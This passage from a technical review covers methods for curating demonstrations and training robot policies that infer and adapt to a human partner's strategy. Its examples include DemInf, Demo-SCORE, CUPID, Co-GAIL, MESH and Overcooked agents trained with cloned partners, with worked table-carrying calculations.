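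Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, judge demonstrations by their own properties. Their method, DemInf, favours data with high mutual information between states and actions:

$$I(S; A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

The first term rewards variety in the actions overall, and the second penalises actions that are hard to predict from the state. DemInf compresses each state and action chunk into a few numbers, estimates each step's contribution from the distances to its nearest neighbours, and averages these over a demonstration to score it. The researcher then removes the demonstrations with the lowest scores.

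Hejna and colleagues point out that a demonstrator may know something the policy can't observe. If $Z$ is this hidden information, then

$$H(A \mid S) \ge I(A; Z \mid S)$$

They use this as a reason to prefer data with low conditional entropy, in which hidden information has less effect. But when $Z$ is a signal from the partner, it would be better to give it to the policy. For the choice of route, $H(A)$ and $H(A \mid S)$ are both 0.97 bits if the state leaves out the partner, so the mutual information is 0. If the state includes a signal that reveals the partner's route, $H(A \mid S)$ falls to 0 and the mutual information rises to 0.97 bits. Removing every recording of route B would then return it to 0. Losing a strategy can therefore leave the mutual information unchanged or reduce it greatly, depending on what the researcher includes in the state.

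DemInf can also score a long pause highly because a robot that stands still is easy to predict, so Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses first. But in joint work, a pause may be the correct response to a partner who isn't ready. A robot trained on data without these pauses would probably hand over tools too early even more often.

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the robot's own attempts to decide which demonstrations to keep. The method, Demo-SCORE, trains a policy on all the demonstrations and has it attempt the task at several stages of training. A small classifier learns to predict from the robot's pose whether an attempt will succeed. To avoid overfitting to one stage, the team chooses the classifier that does best on attempts from another. Demo-SCORE then discards every demonstration whose average predicted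 success is below the average for the attempts. On the square nut task, ten attempts per stage were enough for a success rate of 92.0%. In a real-world task with a strawberry, the method mostly discarded demonstrations of approaching the strawberry from above, which people had managed but the robot could not do reliably.

An attempt at a joint task can also fail because of the partner. Suppose the robot takes route A 60% of the time, its partners independently do the same, and an attempt succeeds only if they match. The robot then succeeds in 60% of its attempts at route A, 40% of those at route B, and 52% overall. A classifier that receives only the robot's pose would learn these rates, and the rule would discard every recording of route B, even though the robot can carry out that route well and fails there more often only because fewer partners choose it.

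Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each demonstration affects the policy's chance of success. They use *influence functions*, which approximate how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight, without retraining it. For a demonstration $\xi$,

$$\Psi(\xi) = E_{\tau}\!\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

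Here $\tau$ is an attempt by the trained policy, $H$ is its length, and $R(\tau)$ is $+1$ for success and $-1$ for failure. $\Psi_a$ measures how much the probability of one action in the attempt would rise if one demonstrated step were given more weight. A demonstration gets a high score if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and a low score if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely. The estimate used 100 attempts per task in simulation and 25 on a real robot.

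An experiment in the CUPID paper shows how a quality score can remove the wrong strategy. A robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf, either by sliding it or by picking it up and placing it. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. Changing the distribution of weight in the bin then made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. After curation with CUPID, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. DemInf gave the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations lower quality scores, and the policy trained on its selection kept sliding the bin. Demo-SCORE could not run because it needs some successes to compare with the failures.

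CUPID would still make recordings of route B seem harmful in the table example. With the same independent partners as before, attempts at route A have an average return of $+0.2$ and those at route B $-0.2$. One precaution is to rank recordings only against others with the same strategy label, so that a clumsy carry on route B is compared with other carries on route B and the route itself stays in the dataset. This would have been a mistake in the bin experiment, where sliding really had stopped working, so whether to protect a strategy depends on why it fails.

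| Method | What it scores | Who made the demonstrations | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Agreement with a base policy | People working alone | Square nut, operator 4: 27.3% → 37.3% |
| DemInf | Predictability and variety of actions | People working alone | Moving a can: over 10% better than with all data |
| Demo-SCORE | Success of similar attempts | People working alone, and scripts | Square nut: 79.9% → 94.4% |
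| CUPID | Influence on success | People working alone, except in one task | Taking a book off a shelf: 44% → 84% |

Robomimic's hammer task requires two arms, so Mandlekar and colleagues had two operators record each demonstration together. Two experienced operators recorded the less varied dataset, and six pairings of better, average and worse operators recorded 50 demonstrations each for the mixed one. CUPID, combined with a quality score, selected less than a third of the 300 mixed demonstrations, and a policy trained on them did better than a published diffusion policy with ten times as many parameters. This shows that curation can work on recordings of pairs. But a single policy controlled both arms, so the result doesn't show that curation preserves responses to a partner who decides independently.

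The amount of data worth removing varied greatly between tasks. Agia and colleagues found that about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, but removing almost any demonstrations from the square nut task made the policy worse. Hejna and colleagues likewise got slightly better results with all their data than with the filtered half on a task where a robot put a pen in a cup.

*Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses influence functions, but measures how much each demonstration improves predictions on a small set of examples of the desired behaviour. It reports success rates up to 23.2% higher than older methods in robomimic and up to 30.0% higher on real robots. For a dataset of pairs, that small set would have to include examples of every strategy worth keeping. If it contained only route A, recordings of route B would probably score badly.

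Researchers disagree about whether to remove whole recordings or only parts of them. *WARP-RM* (2026) argues that discarding a whole episode wastes its good parts and keeping it retains its mistakes. Chen and colleagues got similar results on the square nut task with whole episodes (94.4%) and chunks (93.4%). *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) scored each phase of a task with a different metric, which was never the best of the three strategies compared on any of its three tasks. Hejna and colleagues advise against filtering single steps by their score, because important moments such as closing the gripper are hard to predict. The moment when two people agree on a route is also important and hard to predict. Any cut to a joint recording should cover both people, because one carrier's correction makes no sense without the slip that caused it.

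### Filter, rebalance, label or collect more

Filtering makes the data more consistent, and keeping every strategy covers more partners. Suppose a robot trained only on route A succeeds with 90% of partners who want route A and 10% of those who want route B. A robot trained on both routes, with labels, succeeds with 80% of each group, including the times when it misjudges what the partner wants. If a share $p$ of partners wants route A, filtering has the higher average when

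$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) > 0.8$$

which means $p > 0.875$. Filtering wins only if more than 87.5% of partners choose route A. With the 60% in the example, it gives an average of 58%, compared with 80% for keeping both.

If nobody labels the routes, a robot that picks one at random in the proportions 60/40 matches its partner 52% of the time. With a success rate of 90% after a match and 10% after a clash, it succeeds in about 52% of carries. Filtering to route A does better, so an experiment that compared only filtered data with an unlabelled mixture would favour filtering and leave out the best option.

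The threshold also depends on how willing partners are to adapt and how well the labels work. If half of those who prefer route B would adapt and follow the robot successfully, filtering does better above 75%. If no partners adapt and the labelled robot succeeds with only 70% of each group, the threshold is also 75%.

There may be too few recordings to tell which side of the 87.5% threshold the partners are on. With 80 recordings from 40 pairs, an observed share of 90% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the population share could easily be below the threshold. The average also obscures the filter's effect on people who prefer route B, whose success rate falls from 80% to 10%.

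*Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) provides some evidence that labeling data can work better than deleting it. It studies recordings whose written instruction doesn't match what the robot did. A policy trained on the uncorrected data succeeded 73.8% of the time. Removing the mismatched recordings raised this to 78.8%, and correcting their instructions raised it to 90.0%. Removal particularly hurt the object-placing stage, which needs many examples of precise movement. These labels describe tasks, not strategies, but the reason for keeping the data is similar, because a recording with a wrong or missing label can still teach the robot how to move.

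During training, the policy takes the strategy label as an extra input. Once deployed, the robot has to infer the label from its partner's behaviour, as policies with learned strategy codes do.

*Rebalancing* gives the rarer strategy more weight. To make the two routes count equally, each recording of route A gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and each recording of route B gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. This can help the robot learn how to follow route B, but not when to take it. A robot that picks each route half the time clashes with half of its partners, whatever they prefer. Rebalancing worked in the bin experiment because the right choice there depended on the bin, not on another person.

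These considerations lead to different treatments for different findings:

| Finding | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A slip or failed carry that teaches no useful recovery | Filter |
| A choice that depends on the partner, with many pairs for each option | Keep and label |
| The same, but with one option much rarer | Label, then rebalance |
| A strategy from only one or two pairs | Collect more |
| Variation that nothing in the recordings explains | Look for a missing cue before filtering |

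Extra weight can't replace new recordings. If only two pairs took a third route, C, increasing the weight of their four carries tenfold would make the policy fit the same four paths more closely, including the pairs' private signals. New recordings should come from other pairs, who can be told to take route C. The protocol already includes 40 instructed carries along routes A and B in the training groups. These can help the robot learn both routes, but they don't count towards the estimate of $p$.

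## Policies that infer which strategy the partner is using

To use a policy trained on labelled recordings, the robot has to infer the label from what the partner does before the two of them reach the pillar. Let $h_t$ stand for everything the robot has observed up to time $t$. Its behaviour then splits into two factors:

$$\pi(a^2_t \mid h_t) = \sum_z \pi(a^2_t \mid o^2_t, z)\; b_t(z), \qquad b_t(z) = P(z \mid h_t)$$

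The first factor is the policy for strategy $z$. The second is the robot's *belief*, the probability of each strategy given the evidence so far. Because the two are separate, the robot keeps a competent policy for route B even while route B looks unlikely. The formula describes a robot that samples a strategy at random according to these probabilities. The robot could instead choose the most likely strategy, or wait until it is more certain.

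### Updating the belief

Before the partner has done anything, the belief in route B is its share of the recordings, 0.4. Suppose people tend to turn their shoulders towards a route shortly before they take it, and this cue is right 80% of the time on either route. If the partner's shoulders turn towards B, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(B \mid \text{cue for } B) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.32}{0.44} \approx 0.73$$

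The calculation is quicker with odds, the probability of B divided by the probability of A. Each cue for B multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each cue for A divides them by 4.

| Cues so far | Odds of route B | Probability of route B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| One for B | 2.67 | 0.73 |
| Two for B | 10.67 | 0.91 |
| One for A | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| One for each | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The figure of 0.91 applies only if the two cues are independent, meaning that on a given route, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. A turn of the shoulders and a later pull on the table might be nearly independent, but five camera images of the same turn are not. A robot that counted each image as a new cue would be over 99% sure of route B, when it should be 73% sure because it has seen only one cue.

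The robot's starting belief about a partner can change with experience. Of the 40 training pairs, 14 took route B twice and four took each route once. If two of those four began with B, then 14 of the 16 pairs that began with B repeated it. If people are as consistent with a robot as with each other, the robot could therefore start with a probability of 0.88, instead of 0.4, that a partner who took route B last time will take it again.

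Partners also change their minds during a carry. If the robot assumes a 5% chance of this between two cues, it lowers a belief of 0.91 to 0.87 before the next cue. Without this correction, a robot that has seen many cues for B would need just as many for A before it stopped favoring B.

### When to commit and when to wait

Waiting gives the robot more evidence but takes time. Suppose a clash delays the pair by 8 seconds and each new cue takes 1 second to arrive. With no cue, the robot's best choice is route A, which leads to a clash 40% of the time, for an average delay of 3.2 seconds. If the robot waits for one cue and follows it, it clashes 20% of the time. The average delay is then 1.6 seconds from clashes plus 1 second of waiting, or 2.6 seconds in total, so the robot should wait.

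Whether the robot should wait another second for a second cue depends on the first. After a cue for A, a contrary cue would only bring the belief in B back to 0.4, so the robot would take route A either way and has no reason to wait. After a cue for B, a contrary cue would change the decision, and waiting would reduce the chance of a clash from 0.27 to 0.20. This would save about 0.6 seconds on average, less than the one-second wait. If a clash caused a 20-second delay, waiting would save about 1.5 seconds, and the robot should wait.

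The robot can walk slowly straight ahead while it waits, because this works for both routes until the pair gets close to the pillar. Blending the two turns in proportion to the belief gives a direction that is wrong for either route. With a belief of 0.73 in route B, the blended sideways direction is about 0.45, less than half of the turn that route B needs.

The robot and its partner may each be waiting for the other to move, so a designer can make the robot start towards the more likely route once it has waited longer than the recorded pairs usually did. The partner can then follow or pull the other way, and either response gives the robot a new cue.

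### Partner types from demonstrated sequences

Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues built an early robot that reasons this way, described in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014; conference version 2015). They started from the observation that people have many small preferences but teams usually follow only a few high-level strategies. Their hidden variable is the partner's *type*, meaning what the partner wants the robot to do. For the table, the type would be the route the person wants the robot to take.

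To find the types, they clustered sequences of alternating human and robot actions. Each cluster is a table of the probabilities that one action follows another. The algorithm starts with random tables, assigns every sequence to the table that makes it most likely, recalculates the tables from the sequences assigned to them, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Nikolaidis and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion,

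$$\text{BIC} = \log L - \frac{d}{2} \log n$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data, $d$ the number of free parameters and $n$ the number of data points. With six possible actions, each additional cluster adds 6 × 5 = 30 parameters. For 54 sequences, it would therefore have to raise the log-likelihood by about 60 to be worth including.

The next step applied inverse reinforcement learning to each type separately, to find a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. A planner then computed a robot policy that maximises the expected reward given the belief about the type. Doing nothing is one of the robot's actions, so the planner compares waiting with committing in the same calculation, much as in the example of the 8-second clash.

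In the main experiment, a person placed three screws and a robot drilled them. Eighteen people provided three sequences each. Clustering found two types: people who wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, and people who wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was in. In tests that held out one person at a time, the type assigned to that person matched an expert's label 96.5% of the time. In simulations where the person placed screws in an increasingly random order, the policy based on types kept its reward, while an older method that learned only from that person's demonstrations got worse.

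Nikolaidis and colleagues collected their drilling data from human-robot pairs, although they describe their method as learning from human teams. Each person swapped roles with the robot, drilling while it placed the screws. The robot's order of actions matched a human's 88% of the time, which the researchers considered close enough to test the clustering. The robot didn't have to infer a new person's type during the work because that person had just demonstrated three complete sequences.

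A second task did require inference during the work. The robot held a large box while the person refinished its left and right sides in either order. Data from six people gave two types, left side first and right side first. In the demonstration, the person first walked to the right, and the robot's belief in "right side first" rose, but it kept still. The person then moved to the left, and the robot turned the box once its belief was clear enough. A robot that had acted on the first cue would have presented the wrong side. However, the demonstration was a single run, and the researchers had manually set how strongly each hand position counted as evidence.

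### One policy per strategy

Zhao, Simmons and Admoni clustered the *Overcooked* recordings of human pairs and used the clusters to build an agent called MESH. MESH is closer to the table problem because its strategies describe the pair's joint behavior and come from human-human demonstrations.

Each cluster had a *proxy human*, a model that stands in for a person, which was cloned from all the recordings and then fine-tuned on that cluster. Inverse reinforcement learning gave each cluster its own reward, based on six events such as placing an onion or serving soup. Reinforcement learning then produced one agent policy per cluster, trained with that cluster's proxy human as its partner.

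During a game, MESH scores each strategy $k$ by how badly it predicts the partner. Let $\pi^H_k$ be the policy for strategy $k$ applied from the partner's position, and $a^H_j$ the partner's action at step $j$. The penalty is

$$d^k_t = \sum_{j \le t} \gamma^{\,t-j} \Big[ \max_a \pi^H_k(a \mid s_j) - \pi^H_k(a^H_j \mid s_j) \Big]$$

The bracket is zero if the partner does what the strategy considers most likely. The factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, reduces the influence of older actions, so the agent can follow a partner who changes strategy. MESH divides the penalties by their sum to get $\tilde d^k$, and then computes the weights

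$$w_k = \frac{1 - \tilde d^k}{\sum_i \big(1 - \tilde d^i\big)}$$

These weights differ from the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Their denominator always equals the number of strategies minus one. With two strategies, one that has predicted every action so far gets all of the weight after the first informative action, even if the other was only slightly worse. With five strategies, a perfect predictor can never get more than a quarter of the weight. The weights also don't depend on how common each strategy is in the recordings. In the table example, a single cue for B would give route B a weight of 1, whereas Bayes' rule gives it a probability of 0.73.

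MESH then multiplies each policy's action probabilities by these weights, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total. Its actions are discrete, such as stepping north or picking up a plate, so it picks one action instead of blending several. It can still choose an action that is every policy's second choice.

In an online study, 125 people played five kitchens with MESH and with an agent trained with a single proxy human cloned from all the pairs. MESH teams served significantly more orders in two kitchens, with no significant difference in the other three. In four kitchens, the person and agent in MESH teams spent more time working at the same time. Participants clearly preferred MESH in one kitchen and the other agent in another.

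Zhao and colleagues suspect that the learned rewards were too similar, which would have made the strategy policies similar to each other and to the baseline. If so, identifying the partner's strategy couldn't help much, because the agent would have acted nearly the same way whichever strategy it identified. The study also can't show how much of the improvement came from inference, because the two agents differed in their rewards and training partners too. A version of MESH with fixed weights would have separated these effects.

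In a simulated experiment, two agents with the same strategy sometimes did worse together than two with different strategies. The researchers suggest that the best response to a partner may be a complementary strategy, so copying the partner is not always right. Matching strategies can't cause this problem in the table-carrying task, because both carriers must take the same route. In a kitchen, however, the best partner for someone who insists on cooking everything may be one who only fetches plates.

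*From Following to Leading* uses a similar design in a more varied version of *Overcooked* called ChefBench. Its agent, TALENTS, groups recorded play into types of teammate. It tracks a changing partner with a regret-minimisation algorithm, which is designed to do nearly as well as the best single choice in hindsight. Tests still showed a large gap between teams with agents and teams of people.

### How Co-GAIL learns a strategy code

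Nikolaidis and colleagues first found the strategies and then trained policies for them, as did MESH. Co-GAIL, by Wang and colleagues, learns the strategies and the policies together. It replaces the label with a *strategy code* $z$, a pair of numbers between $-1$ and $1$ whose values have no meanings assigned beforehand.

Co-GAIL has three networks. The co-policy $\pi(a^1, a^2 \mid s, z)$ takes the code as an additional input. The discriminator $D$ estimates whether a combination of state and actions comes from the recordings or from the co-policy. The recognition network $\psi$ estimates the code from the recent states and the person's last action. Training repeats four steps:

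1. Choose a code and let the co-policy play both parts of the task in simulation.
2. Adjust the recognition network and the co-policy with two losses, $L_z$ and $L_a$.
3. Train the discriminator to tell the simulated behaviour from the recorded behaviour.
4. Train the co-policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for recorded behaviour.

The third and fourth steps are *generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL. The two networks pursue opposite goals in

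$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D}\; E_{\text{recorded}}\big[\log D(s, a^1, a^2)\big] + E_{\text{simulated}}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s, a^1, a^2)\big)\big]$$

Unlike behaviour cloning, this method shows the co-policy where its own actions lead. It therefore requires a simulator.

With these steps alone, the co-policy could ignore the code and always take route A. The first loss discourages this:

$$L_z = E\,\lVert \psi(h) - z \rVert$$

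Here $h$ is a stretch of behaviour that the simulated person produced with code $z$. The loss is small only if $\psi$ can recover the code from the behaviour, so different codes must produce distinguishable behaviour. Training pushes the variational policies described earlier in the opposite direction, because it penalises information in the hidden variable.

Different behaviour need not mean different routes, though. The simulated person could take route A at a different speed for each code. The recognition network would read the code from the speed, $L_z$ would be close to zero, and route B would still be missing. The second loss therefore uses the recordings:

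$$L_a = E_{\text{recorded}}\,\lVert \pi^1(s, \psi(h)) - a^1 \rVert$$

The recognition network turns a recorded stretch of behaviour into a code, and the human half of the co-policy, $\pi^1$, has to reproduce the recorded person's action from that code. If $\pi^1$ always turned to $-1$, each recorded turn to $+1$ would add an error of 2. The two networks can avoid this error by using some codes only for route B. But the loss averages over all the data, so a route found in 5% of recordings has an eighth of the influence of one found in 40%.

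When the robot works with a real partner, the recognition network estimates a code from the partner's behaviour at every step, and the robot acts on that estimate. The estimate is a single point with no measure of certainty, so Co-GAIL has no direct equivalent of waiting until the belief reaches a threshold.

### Results with simulated and recorded partners

Wang and colleagues tested Co-GAIL on three simulated tasks. In a two-dimensional game, one player presses a button to unlock a room while the other fetches a treasure from it. The players can use four strategies, which differ in who goes where and in what order. In the handover task, the agents can pass the object anywhere between them. In the drawer task, the robot either opens a drawer for the person or takes the object and puts it in while the person handles the drawer. Two people recorded the demonstrations for each task: 60 for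 the game, 160 for the handover and 120 for the drawer.

MA-GAIL trains a co-policy and a discriminator without a code. MA-InfoGAIL adds the code and $L_z$, and Co-GAIL then adds $L_a$. DIAYN, another competing method, rewards the simulated person for behaving in as many different ways as possible, whether or not real people behave in those ways.

The table gives success rates for two tests. In the first, the robot half worked with its own model of the human, using codes from across the code space. In the second, a replay test, it worked with recorded human movements that were not in its training data and could not react to it.

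| Method | Game, own model | Game, replay | Handover, own model | Handover, replay | Drawer, own model | Drawer, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, robot only | – | 21.1% | – | 13.3% | – | 15.0% |
| Cloned human model, then GAIL | – | 27.2% | – | 14.1% | – | 16.6% |
| MA-GAIL | 78.5% | 30.0% | 99.2% | 23.7% | 46.2% | 21.0% |
| MA-InfoGAIL | 80.2% | 40.0% | 96.4% | 27.8% | 51.7% | 26.6% |
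| DIAYN | 80.2% | 44.4% | 86.2% | 22.7% | 45.4% | 18.3% |
| Co-GAIL | 82.1% | 53.3% | 81.2% | 43.9% | 31.6% | 40.0% |

In the handover, MA-GAIL almost never failed with its own human model, but it failed in three quarters of the replays. The plotted positions show that MA-InfoGAIL's handovers were concentrated in part of the space the demonstrators had used, while Co-GAIL's covered more of it. This may explain the failures, since a robot and a human model that learn together can settle on the easiest place to meet, while recorded people reach elsewhere. Co-GAIL scored lower with its own human model, at 81.2%, partly because that model was harder to coordinate with.

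Adding the code and $L_z$ to MA-GAIL raised the replay scores by 4 to 10 points, and adding $L_a$ raised them by another 13 to 16. $L_a$ therefore accounts for most of the gain, although the scores varied considerably between the three training runs. The team also reported the score of each method's best saved version, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

To test how the methods handle rare strategies, the team trained them on two unbalanced versions of the game data. In the first, two strategies made up about 17% of the demonstrations each and the other two about 33% each. The second reversed these proportions. Co-GAIL produced all four strategies both times and generated more of the rarer ones than its competitors, some of which omitted them. But 17% of 60 demonstrations is about ten, so the result is weak evidence about a route that only 5% of pairs take. The experiment also measured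 how often the human model used each strategy but didn't test whether the robot could help a person who used it.

### Four people try Co-GAIL

Four people then controlled the human character in the simulation, with a joystick for the game and a phone for the other tasks. Each did 20 trials with each method on each task, in random order and without knowing which method controlled the robot. The table gives the average success rate across the four people, with the lowest and highest individual rates in brackets.

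| Method | Game | Handover | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, robot only | 63% (50–70) | 29% (10–65) | 10% (5–15) |
| MA-GAIL | 53% (45–65) | 33% (20–50) | 29% (25–35) |
| MA-InfoGAIL | 64% (40–85) | 59% (25–90) | 41% (35–50) |
| Co-GAIL | 89% (80–100) | 73% (70–75) | 61% (50–70) |

In the handover, MA-InfoGAIL succeeded in 90% of trials with one person and 25% with another. According to Wang and colleagues, the first person happened to hand over the object in the small area that this method favoured. MA-InfoGAIL therefore resembles the robot that always takes route A. Co-GAIL did worse with the first person, at 70%, but its success rate stayed between 70% and 75% with everyone.

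Co-GAIL also did much better with live people than in the replays, with a handover success rate of 73% compared with 43.9%. Live people can move their hands to meet the robot's, while recorded movements are fixed. The team had asked users to keep their movements similar within each round of trials so that the methods faced comparable partners, which may have limited how much the users adapted.

Four users are too few to estimate how well Co-GAIL would work in a wider population. The demonstrations for each task also came from only two people, so the strategy code covers variation within one pair's behaviour but not differences between pairs. All the trials took place in simulation.

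The researchers also have to decide in advance which agent leads and which follows. The recognition network infers the strategy from the person's behaviour, so a table-carrying robot trained this way could follow a partner to either side of the pillar. If the partner stopped and waited for the robot to choose, the network would have little behaviour to infer a strategy from. Wang and colleagues list switching roles during a task as future work.

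### Joint plans without an explicit code

In 2022, Ng and colleagues built a table-carrying planner that generated possible future paths for the team. It used a variational recurrent neural network, which combines a memory of past movement with a random variable at each step. It did not use a single strategy code for the whole carry. In a study with human partners, it did better on task measures than a conventional planner that searches for clear paths by growing random branches, and people were significantly more likely to mistake it for a human.

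The same group's Diffusion Co-Policy plans actions instead of paths. It is a diffusion model with a Transformer, a network that can relate any part of a sequence to any other. It outputs an action chunk for both carriers, and the robot executes the first part of its own half before planning again. The model also receives the person's past actions as input (Ng's 2023 thesis, *Long-horizon prediction for human-robot collaboration*). If the person pulls towards route B, joint plans for that route can therefore become more likely, although no part of the network explicitly represents the route.

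A joint plan doesn't bind the live partner. After one cue for B, a perfectly trained co-policy should generate plans for route B 73% of the time and plans for route A 27% of the time. If it samples one plan and the partner's route has the same probabilities, they clash with a probability of

$$2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 \approx 0.40$$

Taking the more likely route would lower this to 0.27. Each time the robot replans, it can use new cues to correct itself, but it also samples again and may switch routes. A co-policy that samples its plans therefore infers the partner's strategy well but chooses its own route at random, unless a designer adds a rule such as generating many plans and following the majority.

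Ng and colleagues report that Diffusion Co-Policy outperformed other learned policies at carrying a table with a person, in simulation and in real environments. They also observed qualitatively that the carriers adapted to each other, switched the lead during a carry, and wasted little force pulling against each other. The switching matters because Co-GAIL requires fixed roles. However, switching is harder to interpret than a success rate, because an observer has to judge from the movements who was leading, and a partner who gave way could look like one who had agreed to the switch.

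Ng also tested mixture density models, which captured the several modes in the human-human demonstrations but did not predict action sequences accurately for the carrying task. The thesis reports high success rates for the co-policy with real people and collaborative behaviour in settings outside the training data.

Relying on the partner's past actions has a practical drawback. When *Robots that Collaborate* used Diffusion Co-Policy as a comparison method for two robots, the robots had to exchange information explicitly. A person sends no such signal, so a robot has to reconstruct the person's actions from force, motion or images, and any errors would affect its plans.

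### Choosing a strategy in words

A strategy code made of two numbers is hard for a designer to use, because nobody knows in advance which numbers mean "take route B". *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) uses language instead. The name comes from a psychological theory that silent self-talk mediates between what people perceive and what they do. The researchers take the theory as inspiration and don't claim that their system works like the mind.

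Their method, MIMIC, adds a short description $m$ between the situation and the action:

$$p(a \mid s) = \int p(a \mid s, m)\; p(m \mid s)\, dm$$

This has the same form as the sum over strategies at the start of the section, with a description in place of the route. During training, a vision-language model describes the different behaviours in the demonstrations, so nobody has to label them by hand. A diffusion policy learns to choose actions based on the situation and the description. A variational model learns to generate a compressed numerical form of the description from the recent states and actions.

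At run time, MIMIC generates a new description at fixed intervals and keeps it until the next one. Like the length of an action chunk, the length of the interval is a trade-off between keeping to one strategy and responding to the partner.

A designer can also write the first description. MIMIC then starts with the described behaviour and generates further descriptions itself where needed. The designer can therefore request a particular style from a policy trained on mixed data, without new demonstrations or a separate policy for each style.

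Trivedi and colleagues studied imitation and steering on D3IL, a set of robot manipulation tasks with varied human demonstrations. They report that MIMIC produced more varied behaviour than other cloning methods and matched the demonstrations more closely, often with a higher success rate. In two-player *Overcooked* with proxy humans as partners, MIMIC agents consistently earned higher shared rewards than other cloned agents.

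The *Overcooked* result is evidence that descriptions help cooperation, but it does not show that a designer's instruction helps a partner. Steering determines which strategy the agent uses, and the partner may want a different one. MIMIC's own descriptions draw on recent states, which may include the partner's movements, so they could avoid this mismatch if they reflected the partner's behaviour. But they are trained only to match the recorded behaviour, and the vision-language model may have described something else that varied between recordings, such as speed.

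Words have one practical advantage over a learned code. If the partner says "left", a designer could pass the word directly to the policy as a description, and the robot would not have to infer the route from how the partner's shoulders turn.

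## Training for a partner who reacts to the agent

A policy that correctly identifies which route the partner wants can still fail if it was trained only on recordings, because they don't show how a partner would react to a mistake that person 2 never made. Co-GAIL reduces this problem by training the policy in simulation, but only with a human model that is trained alongside it.

Developers have three main ways to prepare a robot for a partner who reacts to it. The robot can practise with a simulated partner cloned from the recordings, which requires a simulator and a reward. People can make new recordings with the learned robot in place, which takes more of their time and can only start once the robot works moderately well. Or the controller can let the partner overrule the robot by pushing, which requires a robot that senses force and gives way safely. Some researchers instead skip recordings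 of pairs and train robots for carrying tasks entirely by reinforcement learning in simulation.

### Practising with a cloned partner

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) is the founding study of cloned partners. It tested whether *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, works as well for cooperation as for games like Go. An opponent's mistake in a competitive game can only help the agent, but a partner's mistake in a cooperative game hurts both players. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses the branch of a game worth 8 points because it expects its partner to play perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1 point.

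The team built a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. Its five kitchens pose different problems:

| Kitchen | What the players have to coordinate |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving in a small space without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who does which job, as each player is better placed for some of them |
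| Coordination Ring | Which way to walk around a loop |
| Forced Coordination | Passing items, as neither player can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Handing onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it |

Pairs of people played over the internet. After discarding incomplete games and those with very low scores, the team had between 12 and 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They randomly split these into two groups and trained a clone on each. One clone served as the training partner and the other, the proxy human, was used for testing, so that an agent would not be tested with the exact partner it had trained with.

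The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone take a random action if it had stayed in the same position for three or more steps. This is harmless in a video game, but a physical robot that moved randomly while holding a table could be dangerous, so it would need a different solution.

To train an agent, they treated the cloned partner as part of the environment. If $\hat\pi^H$ is the clone, reinforcement learning looks for the policy

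$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E\Big[\sum_t R(s_t)\Big], \qquad a^1_t \sim \hat\pi^H(\cdot \mid s_t),\quad a^2_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

which is the *best response* to the clone. In most kitchens, an agent that started with a competent clone never learned to play well, because the clone earned the points alone. The team therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy with the clone. They skipped this step in Forced Coordination, where both players have to contribute.

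In simulation, each agent played 400-step games with the proxy human. The agent trained with the clone generally scored highest, and the clone itself came second. Agents trained by self-play or in a small population usually scored lowest, although they scored extremely well with partners like themselves. As a benchmark, another agent trained directly with the proxy human. It outscored all the others, so errors in the clone measurably lowered the score of the agent trained with it.

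The team also tried a planner that computes its actions from a model of the partner. It did well with an exact model of the proxy human, but when it used the clone as its model, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The loops persisted because all the players in that test were deterministic.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of three types of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant after Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, mostly because players seemed to be testing the agent by getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

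The user study did not include the cloned agent. Carroll and colleagues argue that it would have done worse than the agent trained with the clone, because that agent sometimes beat pairs of humans, and an imitator rarely outperforms its demonstrators. This is plausible, but they did not test whether a clone works better with people than a self-play agent does.

Some of the agents' behaviour resembled the problem at the pillar. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually stuck to one direction for each part of the task and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the clone tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when taking a plate to the pot. Carroll and colleagues present these observations as informal.

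The differences between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy human, probably because people learned to work with the self-play agents. The clone doesn't learn during a game, so an agent that trains with it gets no experience of partners who adapt.

### Clones that give way too easily

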